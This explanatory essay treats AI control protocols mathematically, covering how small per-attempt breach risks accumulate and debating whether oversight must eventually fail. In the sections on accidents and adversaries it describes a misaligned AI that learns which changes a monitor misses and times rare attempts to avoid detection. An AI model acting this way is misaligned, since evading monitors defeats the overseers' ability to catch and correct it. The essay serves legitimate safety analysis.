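# Repeated attempts and the eventual failure of AI control protocols

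## How small risks add up over many attempts

An AI control protocol is a set of measures that developers apply to an AI system to prevent serious harm, even harm the system tries to cause. The usual measures are monitoring, limited permissions, review by people or other AI systems, and the ability to shut the system down. Much other work on AI safety tries to give a system good aims. A control protocol has to work even when that effort has failed without anyone knowing.

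No control protocol is perfect, and AI systems now do the same kinds of task millions of times. A protocol that fails once in a million uses looks very safe for any single use, but much less safe over a year of heavy use. Whether such small risks must end in disaster, and how soon, depends on several things that simple arithmetic leaves out. The arithmetic is still the place to start, because most arguments on the subject depend either on it or on rejecting one of its assumptions.

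### A coding agent under review

Suppose a software company has an AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks) write code for its payment system. The agent works on an isolated machine with no access to the live system or customer records. A second AI model scores how suspicious each proposed change looks. An engineer reads the highest-scoring changes and approves or rejects them, and the company can suspend the agent at any time. Together, these measures make up the control protocol. They might be meant to prevent a hidden flaw in the live system that could leak money or data.

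An attempt is one occasion on which something could defeat the protocol, whether by intent or by accident. Suppose the agent writes a harmful change. If the change passes the model and the engineer and does its damage in the live system, the attempt has succeeded, and that is a breach. If somebody notices a failed attempt for what it was, at the review or in the logs a week later, that is detection, and the company can investigate, repair the weak spot or withdraw the agent. (A breach that comes to light afterwards is still a breach.)

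The attempt can also fail without anyone noticing it. For example, the engineer might reject the change because it runs too slowly, or a later edit might overwrite it. Such a silent failure does no harm, but the company learns nothing from it, and the agent remains in place and can try again.

The hazard, a term from survival and reliability statistics, is the probability of a breach at the next attempt, given that none has happened so far. For a machine that has run for ten years, it would be the chance of a breakdown in the eleventh. A hazard can stay level, rise or fall, and much of the disagreement about AI control is about which of these it does.

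### Lucky once or lucky always

On 12 October 1984, a bomb exploded in the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where British prime minister Margaret Thatcher and much of her cabinet were staying for their party's conference. It killed five people but left Thatcher unhurt. The Provisional IRA, the armed group that fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland, claimed the attack in a statement. *IRA bombs British Cabinet in Brighton*, by Mac Eoin in the republican newspaper *An Phoblacht*, reprints the statement, in which the IRA told the government that the attackers "only have to be lucky once", while their targets would have to be "lucky always".

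An intruder needs to find only one weak machine, while the defender has to protect all of them. People in computer security call this the defender's dilemma. Applied to AI, it is discouraging because it implies that a control protocol must work every time, while the system it contains needs to succeed only once.

The opposite intuition is that a hidden wrongdoer has to escape notice every time, because one slip is enough to expose everything. In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, the security author Richard Bejtlich (2009) contrasted this "intruder's dilemma" with the defender's. He argued that an intrusion becomes more likely to be discovered as it spreads to more systems, so the biggest incidents are also the most likely to come to light. ExtraHop, a company that sells network monitoring and so has an interest in promoting this view, likewise says that the defender only has to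 detect one of the intruder's actions.

In both versions, detection depends on how much the defenders can see. Bejtlich noted that security teams often can't control this because they don't own the computers. An intruder can act a thousand times without risking detection if nobody is monitoring that activity.

The Brighton case fits both intuitions. Patrick Magee, the IRA member who planted the bomb, had checked in under a false name almost four weeks before the explosion and hidden the device behind a bath on the sixth floor. The attackers were lucky that police, before Thatcher arrived, searched her suite and other rooms on the first floor but none on the floors above. Afterwards investigators found a partial palm print on the hotel's registration card and matched it to prints that police had taken from Magee as a teenager in 1967. In June 1985 officers following another IRA man saw him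 meet Magee, and arrested both men and three others. The team had been preparing sixteen bombs for London and seaside resorts that summer, and had already planted one in a London hotel. Police found a list of the planned bombs and disabled the one in the hotel.

So Magee's team also had to be lucky every time to avoid detection, and it was not. Detection stopped that team but not the IRA, whose other members later fired mortars at Downing Street in a failed attempt to kill Thatcher's successor, John Major.

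### The chance of at least one breach

Let p be the probability that a single attempt ends in a breach, and suppose for now that p is the same every time and that the attempts do not influence one another. The protocol then holds on one attempt with probability 1 − p. It holds on two attempts in a row with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and on n attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Either the protocol holds every time or there is at least one breach, so the chance of at least one breach is

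1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at one in a million, the results run as follows.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one breach |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 693,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a breach, a million attempts produce one breach on average. About 37% of such runs contain no breach, another 37% contain exactly one, and the remaining 26% contain two or more. The chance of at least one breach is therefore about 63%, not the 100% that people often expect.

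The chance of a breach depends almost entirely on the product of n and p. While n × p is small, the chance is very nearly equal to it, which is why the first rows of the table rise tenfold at each step. As n × p approaches one, the chance starts to grow noticeably more slowly than n × p, and beyond that it gets closer to certainty without reaching it. If each attempt is ten times less likely to succeed, ten times as many attempts carry the same overall risk.

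Under these assumptions, having held so far neither raises nor lowers a protocol's chance of failing at the next attempt. A protocol has about a 50% chance of holding through 693,000 attempts, but one that does still has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at the next.

The number of attempts, n, can be very large. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). Most requests are for things like letters and recipes and give no opening for serious harm. But suppose each user makes one request a week, one request in a thousand does give an opening, and each of those has a one-in-a-million chance of a breach. There would then be 1.2 million attempts a week, and a 70% chance of at least one breach in the first week. If every request were an attempt, which is plainly too pessimistic, the total risk would pass 50% in under six minutes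 and the company could expect 1,200 breaches a week.

By the same formula, a developer would need p to be no higher than about one in a hundred billion to keep the overall chance of a breach below 1% across a billion attempts.

Ordinary tests are too small to reliably find very rare failures. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, contrasts evaluations on thousands of examples with a hypothetical deployed model that handles billions of queries a day. A method of getting past a model's safeguards could fail thousands of times in testing and still work within the first million real attempts. As the table shows, if p is one in a million, there is a 99% chance that a test of 10,000 attempts will include no successes.

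### Accidents and adversaries

So far p has been a plain frequency, like the failure rate of a valve, which suits accidents. A coding agent that misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong files is no more likely to do so when the reviewer is tired. Opportunities for accidents grow with use, and a developer who knows the accident rate and the volume of use can predict the total number of accidents fairly well.

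An adversary, which may be the AI system itself or a person who steers it, can make choices that affect both numbers in the formula.

Suppose harmful code changes come in a thousand equally common kinds, and the company's monitor always catches 999 of them and always misses the other one. An accidental flaw gets through one time in a thousand. An adversary who knows which kind the monitor misses gets through on the first try, while one who doesn't know has to guess and risks detection with each wrong guess. A miss rate measured on accidental flaws would be accurate for those flaws, but it would greatly understate the danger from someone who had studied the monitor.

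An AI system can also make n much smaller by choosing when to act. A system that means harm may complete a million tasks honestly and make an attempt on three of them, or on none, if it judges success too unlikely or the consequences of being caught too severe. The volume of use is therefore only an upper limit on the number of attempts, and multiplying 1.2 billion users by some probability of treachery does not produce a forecast. A small n is not reassuring either, since an adversary who waits is presumably waiting for an occasion on which p is large.

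The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one gives no information about the outcome of another, as with tosses of a coin known to be fair. Multiplying 1 − p by itself gives the chance that the protocol holds twice only if the two attempts are independent.

Correlated failures are failures that occur together more often than they would if they were independent. They are likely when many copies of one AI model work under one monitor, because a blind spot that lets one harmful change through will also let through the next. As an extreme case, suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the monitor has a flaw that lets every attempt succeed, and that without this flaw no attempt succeeds. After a million attempts, the chance of at least one breach is still one in a million, compared with 63% if each attempt had an independent one-in-a-million chance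 of success. But if the flaw exists, there will be a million breaches.

Both versions produce one breach on average. The correlated version is much better if even a single breach would be catastrophic, but the independent version is better if a few scattered breaches would be tolerable and a large number would not.

### Three open questions

How far the 63% applies to a real control protocol turns on three questions.

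The formula assumes that the hazard, p, stays the same on every attempt. In practice, a company that notices failed attempts can fix the weaknesses they exposed, and an adversary that remembers them can improve its next try. If the hazard falls fast enough, there can be a good chance that no breach ever happens, even over an endless series of attempts. If the hazard rises, the table above understates the risk.

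Correlation between failures on different attempts lowers the chance of at least one breach, as in the example of the flawed monitor, but correlation between the failures of different safeguards raises it. If the monitoring model and the engineer each miss one harmful change in a thousand, and their misses are independent, both miss the same change one time in a million. If they always miss the same changes, both miss one in a thousand, and the second safeguard adds no protection.

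The same formula gives the chance of detecting at least one attempt, with the probability of detection in place of p. If each attempt carries a 1% chance of detection, the chance that someone has noticed is 50% by the 69th attempt and about 99% by the 460th. An adversary with a one-in-a-million chance of a breach per attempt needs 693,000 attempts for an even chance of success, so the defenders will almost certainly detect it long before then. Early detection helps the defenders this much only if the first detection leads the company to stop the system, along with every copy that might do the same. If the company rejects the one bad change, files a report and leaves the agent running, the adversary can still make the rest of its 693,000 attempts.

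## The argument that a breach is only a matter of time

Even if no control protocol is perfect, it does not follow that every protocol eventually fails. Eventual failure would be certain if the hazard p were the same on every occasion, because the chance of getting through n occasions without a failure, (1 − p)^n, shrinks towards zero however small p is. But a real hazard can change from one occasion to the next.

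Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

- Attempts continue without end.
- The hazard never drops below some fixed level, however low.
- A breach is irreversible.

It follows that an irreversible breach is certain in the long run. The reasoning is valid. If every attempt made before a breach has at least a one-in-a-billion chance of causing one, the chance that the protocol still holds is at most 50% after 693 million attempts and at most 1% after 4.6 billion, and it keeps falling for as long as attempts continue. "Certain" here means that the chance of a breach never happening is zero if attempts continue forever, even though no finite number of attempts guarantees one.

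If attempts continue forever and the chance of a breach on each attempt, given that none has happened yet, stays above some fixed positive number, a breach is eventually certain. This is true whether or not the breach is irreversible, but irreversibility matters because a company might be able to fix a reversible breach quickly.

### The exact condition

The argument assumes more than it needs. Let h_t be the hazard at attempt t. The chance of holding through n attempts is then

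(1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_n)

This is true whether or not the attempts are independent, because each hazard is already conditional on all earlier attempts having failed. For the monitor that may have a hidden flaw, the hazard is one in a million at the first attempt and zero after that, since a failed first attempt shows that the monitor doesn't have the flaw.

If every hazard is below 1, the chance of never having a breach is above zero exactly when the sum of the hazards is finite.

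If the hazards have an infinite sum, a breach is eventually certain. Since 1 − h is never larger than e^(−h), the chance of holding is at most e^(−S), where S is the sum of the hazards so far, and this goes to zero as S grows without limit. If the sum is finite, then from some attempt onwards the remaining hazards add up to less than one half. The chance of a breach in a run of attempts is never more than the sum of their hazards, so a protocol that reaches this point has a better than even chance of holding forever. It has some chance of reaching this point because only finitely many attempts come first and none of them is sure to succeed.

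Two examples show how fine the line is. Both start at attempt 2, because a hazard of 1/1 would mean a breach at once.

If h_t = 1/t, the chance of holding through attempt n is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (n − 1)/n. Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves 1/n. If h_t = 1/t², each factor equals (t − 1)(t + 1)/t², and the product is (n + 1)/(2n), which never falls below one half.

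| Attempt reached | Chance of no breach if the hazard is 1/t | Chance of no breach if the hazard is 1/t² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 55% |
| 100 | 1% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 50.00005% |

Both hazards fall toward zero without ever reaching it, but a breach is eventually certain with 1/t and has only a 50% chance of ever happening with 1/t². The difference comes from the late attempts. With 1/t, going from attempt 1,000 to attempt 10,000 carries a 90% risk of a breach, and so does going from 10,000 to 100,000. With 1/t², the same two stretches carry risks of about 0.09% and 0.009%.

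The condition determines only whether the chance of never having a breach is zero or more than zero, so it doesn't separate good protocols from bad ones. Keeping the chance of a breach below 1% over all time requires the hazards to add up to about 1% or less, not just to a finite number. An infinite sum, meanwhile, can be harmless in practice. If the hazard at attempt t is 1/(1000t), a breach is certain eventually, but the protocol has about a 97% chance of holding through a trillion attempts. The number of attempts needed for the chance of a breach to reach 50% has about 300 digits.

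### The case against long-run oversight

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), argues in detail that safety measures of this kind will not last. It groups the ways humanity could survive extremely powerful AI over the next few thousand years into four "survival stories". Scientific barriers may prevent such systems, or humanity may ban them. If the systems are built, their goals may give them no reason to destroy humanity (alignment), or people may reliably detect and disable any that would destroy it (oversight). Oversight is in effect a control protocol for a whole civilisation, and the breach it must prevent is extinction, near-extinction or the loss of human autonomy.

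Their case begins with what they call bottlenecks. Most safety techniques depend at some point on a part that can fail, such as a person who has to notice that an AI system is misusing a weapon, a shutdown switch, a lie detector for AI models, or the programmers who write the monitoring code. Some risk gets through each of them. This is good evidence that the hazard stays above zero, but it doesn't show that the hazard stays above some fixed positive level. As the 1/t² example shows, a protocol can be fallible at every attempt and still have a fair chance of never failing.

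Cappelen and colleagues then argue that protocols must meet a very high standard to last that long. At a constant 0.1% risk of failure a year, a protocol has a 99% chance of lasting ten years, a 37% chance of lasting a thousand and a 5% chance of lasting three thousand. For a 90% chance of lasting ten years, the yearly risk can be as high as about one in 95, but for three thousand years it can be no higher than about one in 28,500. They add that the systems will become more capable over this time, and that old safety techniques may not work on the new ones.

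Optimists may answer that AI will also help make AI safer, reducing the risk to almost nothing. Proponents of this argument concede that it might help, but expect the balance between danger and safety to fluctuate. They argue that new capabilities will occasionally outstrip existing safety techniques, and that over a long enough time these dangerous periods will add up to a high probability of destruction, even if there is almost no risk in between.

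This part of their case comes closest to showing that the risks add up to infinity. If every dangerous period carries at least a 1% risk, the chance of destruction reaches 50% by the 69th. But the periods have to stay dangerous. If the first carries a 1% risk and the risk halves each period after that, the risks add up to only 2%, even over an endless series.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that the periods would stay dangerous because researchers will go on making AI systems more powerful as long as the systems are safe. They think somebody with a perfectly controlled system could probably make it much more powerful by giving up a little control, and that the temptation to do so may be overwhelming in the long run. They point out that many existing systems had almost no chance of doing serious harm, yet developers went on to build more powerful ones.

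If they are right, developers will use each gain in safety to build more powerful AI, which would keep the hazard near whatever level they are willing to tolerate. That is a reason to expect both a floor on the hazard and attempts that never stop. But this floor would come from people's choices rather than technical limits, so it would disappear if developers tolerated less and less risk, or if governments made them do so. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that governments could agree on a lasting ban, because AI development is a race in which each participant gains by continuing. The same pressure would work against any milder limit.

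Even if their argument against oversight succeeded completely, destruction would not be certain. Their estimate multiplies the chances that each of the four stories fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Someone who gives every story a 50% chance arrives at a 6.25% chance of destruction. If oversight were certain to fail, the figure would double to 12.5%.

### The comparison with perpetual motion

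Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is more pessimistic. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), he compared controlling superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in every domain) to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He said developers may do well with the next few models, but the systems keep improving and will eventually modify themselves. In his view, lasting control would require making the most complex software ever written free of bugs on the first try, and keeping it that way for a hundred years or more.

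*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) uses a group of language models to break down arguments from the same podcast into their premises, both stated and unstated. Yampolskiy's point that AI systems keep learning and changing supports the premise of endless attempts. He also holds that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, can approach certainty but never reach it. This claim supports a hazard above zero when combined with the unstated premise that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely. His remark that existential risks allow no second chance supports irreversibility.

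The comparison is weaker than it sounds. Conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion, but no known law sets a minimum for the hazard of a control protocol. A perpetual motion machine also has to run without outside energy, whereas engineers can inspect, repair and replace a control protocol for as long as they are around. And a bug leads to a breach only if some attempt hits it.

Yampolskiy has made similar claims in his academic work. In *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (2018), he wrote that cybersecurity tries to reduce the number of successful attacks while AI safety has to prevent all of them, and that this is impossible because every security system eventually fails. In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he concluded that people can hope for safer AI but never for 100% safe AI. In another version of that paper, *On Controllability of AI*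 (2020), he predicted that every future safety mechanism will eventually fail in some way. This prediction is much stronger than the conclusion, because a risk of failure that falls over time as 1/t or as 1/t² never reaches zero, but only 1/t makes eventual failure certain.

In the 2020 paper, he also limits the claim to the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, and leaves easier cases for later. He grants that a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe is fully controllable. Today's coding agents fall between these two cases.

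In the interview he gave a better reason for pessimism than the comparison. He said that people can keep up for a while, but that the gap in intelligence eventually becomes too large. The hazard would then keep rising, and a hazard that keeps rising always has an infinite sum. But this is a forecast that attackers will improve faster than defenders, and it needs its own evidence.

*Designing for perpetual control*, an essay on an internet forum, develops the comparison for a machine that keeps modifying itself. If only a tiny fraction of the possible changes are safe, the author asks, won't the machine eventually make an unsafe one? One reader replied that humanity also keeps learning and changing, so the same logic would apply to its control of itself. The author grants that no machine runs forever, but writes that the longer the term one solves for, the more closely the problem resembles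 perpetual control. By that reasoning, the resemblance is much weaker over twenty years.

### How long control has to last

According to Yampolskiy, researchers generally agree that limits on what a superintelligence can do are temporary at best, which he counts as a weakness. But temporary limits may be enough if control only has to last until something better replaces it, such as systems whose aims people have good reason to trust.

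Suppose a protocol has a constant hazard of one in a billion per attempt and faces a million attempts a year. The chance of a breach is 1% over ten years (ten million attempts) and 95% over three thousand years (three billion attempts). Whether the protocol is adequate therefore depends on how long people need it.

However, a short period keeps the risk low only if it also contains few attempts. If there are a million attempts in the first year and the annual number doubles every year, the total over ten years is 1.023 billion, and the chance of a breach is 64%. Fast growth in the use of AI can therefore remove most of the benefit of a deadline.

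The deadline may also slip. If control has to last until developers solve alignment, and they never do, it has to last indefinitely. Cappelen and colleagues estimate oversight's chances assuming that the other three stories have failed, so oversight has to last the full few thousand years. That is a fair way to multiply the probabilities, but it makes oversight look worse than it would in many plausible futures. If oversight holds for thirty years and trustworthy systems then make it unnecessary, this would presumably count as an alignment story. Yet its chance depends on oversight lasting those thirty years, which might be easy even for a protocol that is almost certain to fail over three thousand.

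### Whether the hazard falls fast enough

If control does have to last indefinitely, what matters is how fast developers can bring the hazard down by finding and repairing weaknesses.

Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends that developers keep adding nines to any system that creates an existential risk. Suppose a control protocol has a 1% risk of failing in its first year, and its developers add a nine every year, so that the risk is 0.1% in the second year and 0.01% in the third. The risks for all years add up to about 1.1%, so the protocol has a 98.9% chance of never failing.

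Now suppose progress slows. The yearly risk is 1% for the first ten years, 0.1% up to year 100, 0.01% up to year 1,000, and so on, with each further tenfold reduction taking about ten times as long as the last. The yearly risks add up to about 10% over the first ten years and another 9% over each later stage. Their sum grows without limit, so a breach is certain in the long run, even though the protocol keeps getting safer. The protocol would still have a 76% chance of lasting a thousand years.

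Growth in use makes the requirement stricter, because the hazard per attempt has to fall faster than use grows. If the number of attempts doubles every year and developers halve the hazard per attempt every year, the yearly risk stays the same, and a breach is again certain.

Neither side provides a hazard rate. Cappelen and colleagues give reasons to expect that danger will keep returning, but they don't estimate how severe the hundredth dangerous period will be compared with the first. Their opponents can describe a hazard that falls fast enough, which proves that eternal safety is mathematically possible but leaves open whether any developer will achieve it. The two sides disagree about whether the hazard summed over endless time is finite, and no finite record can settle that. How large the sum becomes over the next few decades is a more tractable question.

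### Whether a breach is final

Yampolskiy told Fridman that in cybersecurity, the victim of a hack gets a new password and a new credit card and moves on, but with existential risks there is only one chance. Fridman objected that it is a big leap from getting a model to do something unintended to harming billions of people. Yampolskiy replied that the damage from a failure is in proportion to what the system can do, and that today's failures are small because today's systems can't do much harm.

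Koçak and colleagues compared his argument with that of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers such risks overstated. LeCun expects AI to develop gradually and countermeasures to follow each breakthrough, as they have with earlier technologies. Both men consider human extinction unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can currently do. They disagree about how fast dangerous capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures.

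Some breaches are easier to reverse than others. The payment company whose agent slips a flaw into its software can usually refund the money and fix the code, so the number and cost of breaches matter more to it than the chance of at least one. Leaked customer records are harder to get back. If one breach in a thousand is irreversible, the hazard relevant to the argument is a thousandth of the overall hazard, and the finite-sum condition applies to that lower figure. If the lower figure stayed above some positive floor, however low, an irreversible breach would still be certain eventually, but the expected wait would be a thousand times longer, and the many recoverable breaches before then would give people a chance to respond.

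Cappelen and colleagues think this response could save humanity, because a bad enough accident might persuade governments to ban more powerful AI. In one of their scenarios, a safety measure stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Since nothing happens, nobody intervenes, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same measure and destroys humanity. A control protocol that prevents every small disaster may thus also remove the warning that would have ended the attempts. They conclude that people should be ready to make use of accidents, but not that they should let them happen. They also doubt that a ban would last, since no technology ban that followed an accident has yet held for a thousand years.

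### What the critics said

In its first volume, the journal *Philosophy of AI* published four replies to Cappelen and colleagues, which co-editor Löhr lists in an editorial. None targets the argument against oversight. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc disputes only the case against alignment. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred discuss how unrest over automation might lead to a ban.

The closest reply is Dung's (2025) objection, in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, that the four survival stories are not exhaustive. Humanity might survive alongside many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned and beyond anyone's control, because each would stop the others from taking over. Oversight would have failed in any ordinary sense, but no catastrophe would follow. Dung thinks the arguments against oversight do not directly apply to such a world. He regards estimates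 of this type as an upper bound on the risk, since they leave out any survival stories their authors overlooked. In his view, adding a fifth category for "everything else" would not help, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of.

In their response, Cappelen and colleagues accept a world of many competing AI systems as a fifth survival story, but they are less sure that it would be safer than a world with one. The systems might fight instead of bargaining, the misaligned ones might be able to easily destroy humanity despite the others, and the aligned ones might be weaker because alignment reduces their capability somewhat. If the balance between the systems has some chance of collapsing each year, it has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if those yearly chances add up to a finite total, as with the hazards of a control protocol.

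They also accept that their figure is an upper bound, but doubt that it is much too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. The list may be incomplete, but it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason that wasn't on it. The comparison makes their method seem somewhat more reliable than it is, because people know from experience why guests miss parties, but nobody has experience of living alongside superhuman AI. Grossi (2025), in a separate commentary, *What are the odds?*, argues that uncertainty about which outcomes are possible affects every estimate of this kind. He also argues that for someone with no reason to favour one outcome over another, the probability of destruction is higher than it first appears.

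In the fourth reply, Vredenburgh raises a problem for anyone trying to keep the sum of the hazards finite. Each decision to develop or deploy a slightly more advanced AI system adds very little risk, so a cautious decision-maker who judges the decisions one at a time may approve them all, even when the total risk is unacceptable. Cappelen and colleagues answer that an ideal decision-maker would consider how this year's development makes next year's more likely, and would stop when the accumulated risk crossed the limit. They admit that it may be hard in practice to tell when that has happened. The arithmetic supports judging the decisions together, because a rule that allows each deployment a one-in-a-million risk sets no limit on the total if there can always be another deployment. Under a limit on the total risk, the risk allowed for each new deployment would have to shrink as the number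 of deployments grows.

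## How learning from failed attempts changes the odds

The usual way to lower a control protocol's hazard is to find and fix its weaknesses. Testers run a system until it fails, then trace and remove the cause, so that the system fails less often. Engineers call this improvement reliability growth. In software, the best-studied case, repairs make large programs safer, but slowly. The hazard falls roughly as 1/t, and with a 1/t hazard a breach is eventually certain.

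### One fault, then many

Suppose a program contains a single fault, and each random test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering it. Programmers repair the fault as soon as a test triggers it. The chance that the fault remains after t tests is very nearly e^(−Et), where E is the chance that a single test triggers it. That is 37% after 1,000 tests and 0.005% after 10,000, so the extra testing makes the program about 8,000 times less likely to contain the fault.

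Suppose the program has one fault that shows up in one test in ten, another in one test in a hundred, another in one in a thousand, and so on indefinitely. After 1,000 tests, the first two are almost certainly gone. The one-in-a-thousand fault has a 37% chance of remaining and accounts for nearly four fifths of the remaining failure rate, which is about 0.047% per test. After 10,000 tests, that fault is almost certainly gone too, the one-in-ten-thousand fault is now the main contributor, and the failure rate is about 0.0047%. The chance that any given fault remains falls exponentially, but because there is always a rarer fault, ten times as much testing makes the program only ten times safer. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) starts from the same regular spacing, which a NASA study had documented in real programs.

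In a study published in 1984, Ed Adams of IBM found this slow improvement in the fault history of the company's mainframe operating systems. The chance that the next test would fail was proportional to k/t, where t is the amount of testing so far and k is a constant. *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (1999), by Brady, Anderson and Ball, explains this pattern using methods from thermodynamics, but the main steps need only ordinary calculus.

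Let N(t) be the number of faults left after t tests, N₀ the number at the start, and E(t) the chance that the next test fails. (A test that triggers two faults counts twice.) The programmers remove every fault as soon as it causes a failure, so faults disappear at the rate at which tests fail:

dN = −E dt

After t tests the programmers have removed N₀ − N(t) faults, so the average failure rate up to that point is (N₀ − N(t))/t. Because the failure rate falls as testing goes on, the current rate can't be higher than the average so far:

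E(t) ≤ (N₀ − N(t))/t

The programmers can't remove more than N₀ faults, so the failure rate never exceeds N₀/t.

This is only a ceiling, and a program might do much better. To show that large programs don't, Brady and colleagues write E × t = k − g(t), where k is the largest value that E × t reaches and g(t) therefore lies between zero and k. The term g(t) can't keep growing as a power of t, because it can't exceed k. If it shrinks in proportion to 1/t, it soon stops mattering. If it changes very slowly, it is as good as constant and k can absorb it. That leaves

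E ≈ k/t

for any number of tests much larger than the initial number of faults and much smaller than the number of possible inputs.

The second step is less secure than the first because it relies on an observation about software rather than on mathematics. If every fault were equally easy to trigger, the program would improve exponentially, E × t would rise to a peak and then drop to zero, and the constant that remains after absorbing g(t) would be zero. Brady and colleagues set this case aside because large programs are very hard to debug in practice.

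They then work out which mix of faults produces k/t. A fault that fails at rate ε adds ε × e^(−εt) to the failure rate, on average, after t tests. If the density of faults at rate ε is k/ε, the two factors of ε cancel, and adding up over all rates gives

k × ∫ e^(−εt) dε = k/t

With this mix, every tenfold range of failure rates contains the same number of faults, about 2.3k. For example, there are as many faults with failure rates between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand as between one in a million and one in ten million.

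Adams's tables show roughly this mix over several orders of magnitude, although the number of faults drops off faster among those that are easy to trigger. Brady and colleagues think Adams misdescribed the quantity the tables record, and the agreement depends on reading them differently than Adams did. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls the dataset tiny, but one of the few public ones that include how much customers used the software, which IBM knew because it charged by machine usage.

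Not every source finds that the hazard falls as k/t. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, describes most records as a brief early fall followed by a long period at a constant low rate. That would be worse than k/t for a protocol that has to last, because under a constant hazard the risk keeps accumulating at the same rate instead of slowing down.

### The worst case

Bishop and Bloomfield had published a related result three years earlier. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), asked how much harm a single fault could do at most. After t hours of use, a fault with a high failure rate has probably shown itself and gone, while one with a very low rate hardly matters. The worst fault is in between, with a rate of exactly 1/t, and it contributes 1/(et) to the failure rate, where e is about 2.718. A program that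 started with N faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most

N/(et)

If a program started with 100 faults, then after 10,000 hours it should fail no more than once every 272 hours on average. To use the formula, engineers have to estimate the number of faults but not how easy each one is to trigger. The formula is somewhat pessimistic, because a program reaches the bound only if all its faults have the worst possible rate. If the faults' rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the program's true failure rate is about four times lower than the bound.

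In an experiment with three versions of one program, which had 31 distinct faults between them, most of the times between failures were longer than the bound required. The only one that fell far short of the bound came from a fault that a repair had introduced. Faulty repairs are common, and in some experiments one correction in seven was itself faulty (Hatton, 2001, *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure*). But if every seventh repair adds one new fault, programmers make only 17% more repairs in all.

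Slow repair allows more failures. If a fault has to cause d failures before anyone fixes it, Bishop and Bloomfield's bound becomes d times higher. In Adams's data, IBM fixed faults the eighth time customers reported them.

### When the failure is a breach nobody can undo

So far a failure has been something programmers can learn from. If the failure is an irreversible breach, what matters is the chance of never having one. With a hazard of k/t, the hazards between attempt t₀ and attempt t add up to about k × ln(t/t₀), and the chance of getting through them all is

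(t₀/t)^k

| k | Exposure grows tenfold | A thousandfold | A millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98% | 93% | 87% |
| 0.1 | 79% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

If the hazard at attempt t is k/t, with k = 0.1, a protocol that has held for a thousand attempts has about an even chance of reaching a million, and if it does, the same chance of reaching a billion. The total hazard between a thousand attempts and a billion is only twice that between a thousand and a million, whereas under a constant hazard it would be about a thousand times as large.

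A k as low as 0.1 is possible only if most encounters with a weakness end harmlessly. Suppose attempts run into weaknesses in a protocol at a rate of 100/t, and each encounter has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an irreversible breach. In the other 999 cases, the attempt fails, and the company notices and repairs the weakness. The hazard of a breach is then 0.1/t, and a thousandfold increase in exposure leaves a 50% chance of no breach.

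Now suppose the company notices only one failed attempt in ten. Weaknesses last ten times as long, so encounters with them are ten times as frequent, and k rises from 0.1 to 1. The chance of getting through the same thousandfold increase falls from 50% to 0.1%. If the company notices no failed attempts, it repairs nothing. And if nearly every encounter with a weakness is a breach, the company will have few failed attempts to learn from before a breach happens.

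The k/t law eventually stops holding in a system with a finite number of faults, because once the last fault is gone there are no more failures. A large program is too far from that point for it to matter, but a very small one may already have reached it. In *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, Bishop and Bloomfield consider a program so simple that it probably contains no faults, and find that it can have a high chance of surviving any further period, however long. This is a good reason to depend as little as possible on complicated parts, although doing so helps only with weaknesses that a person could in principle count.

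### Paddy and Brian

Random tests are a fair model of accidents. An attacker who looks for weaknesses is another kind of tester, one who keeps the results. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), used an example to argue that this attacker has an enormous advantage. (He is the same Ross Anderson who worked on the k/t law.)

Suppose Windows 2000 contains a million bugs, and each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, whose job is to stop him, has the source code, dozens of people with doctorates, control of the commercial evaluation laboratories, and the benefit of ten million hours of testing a year.

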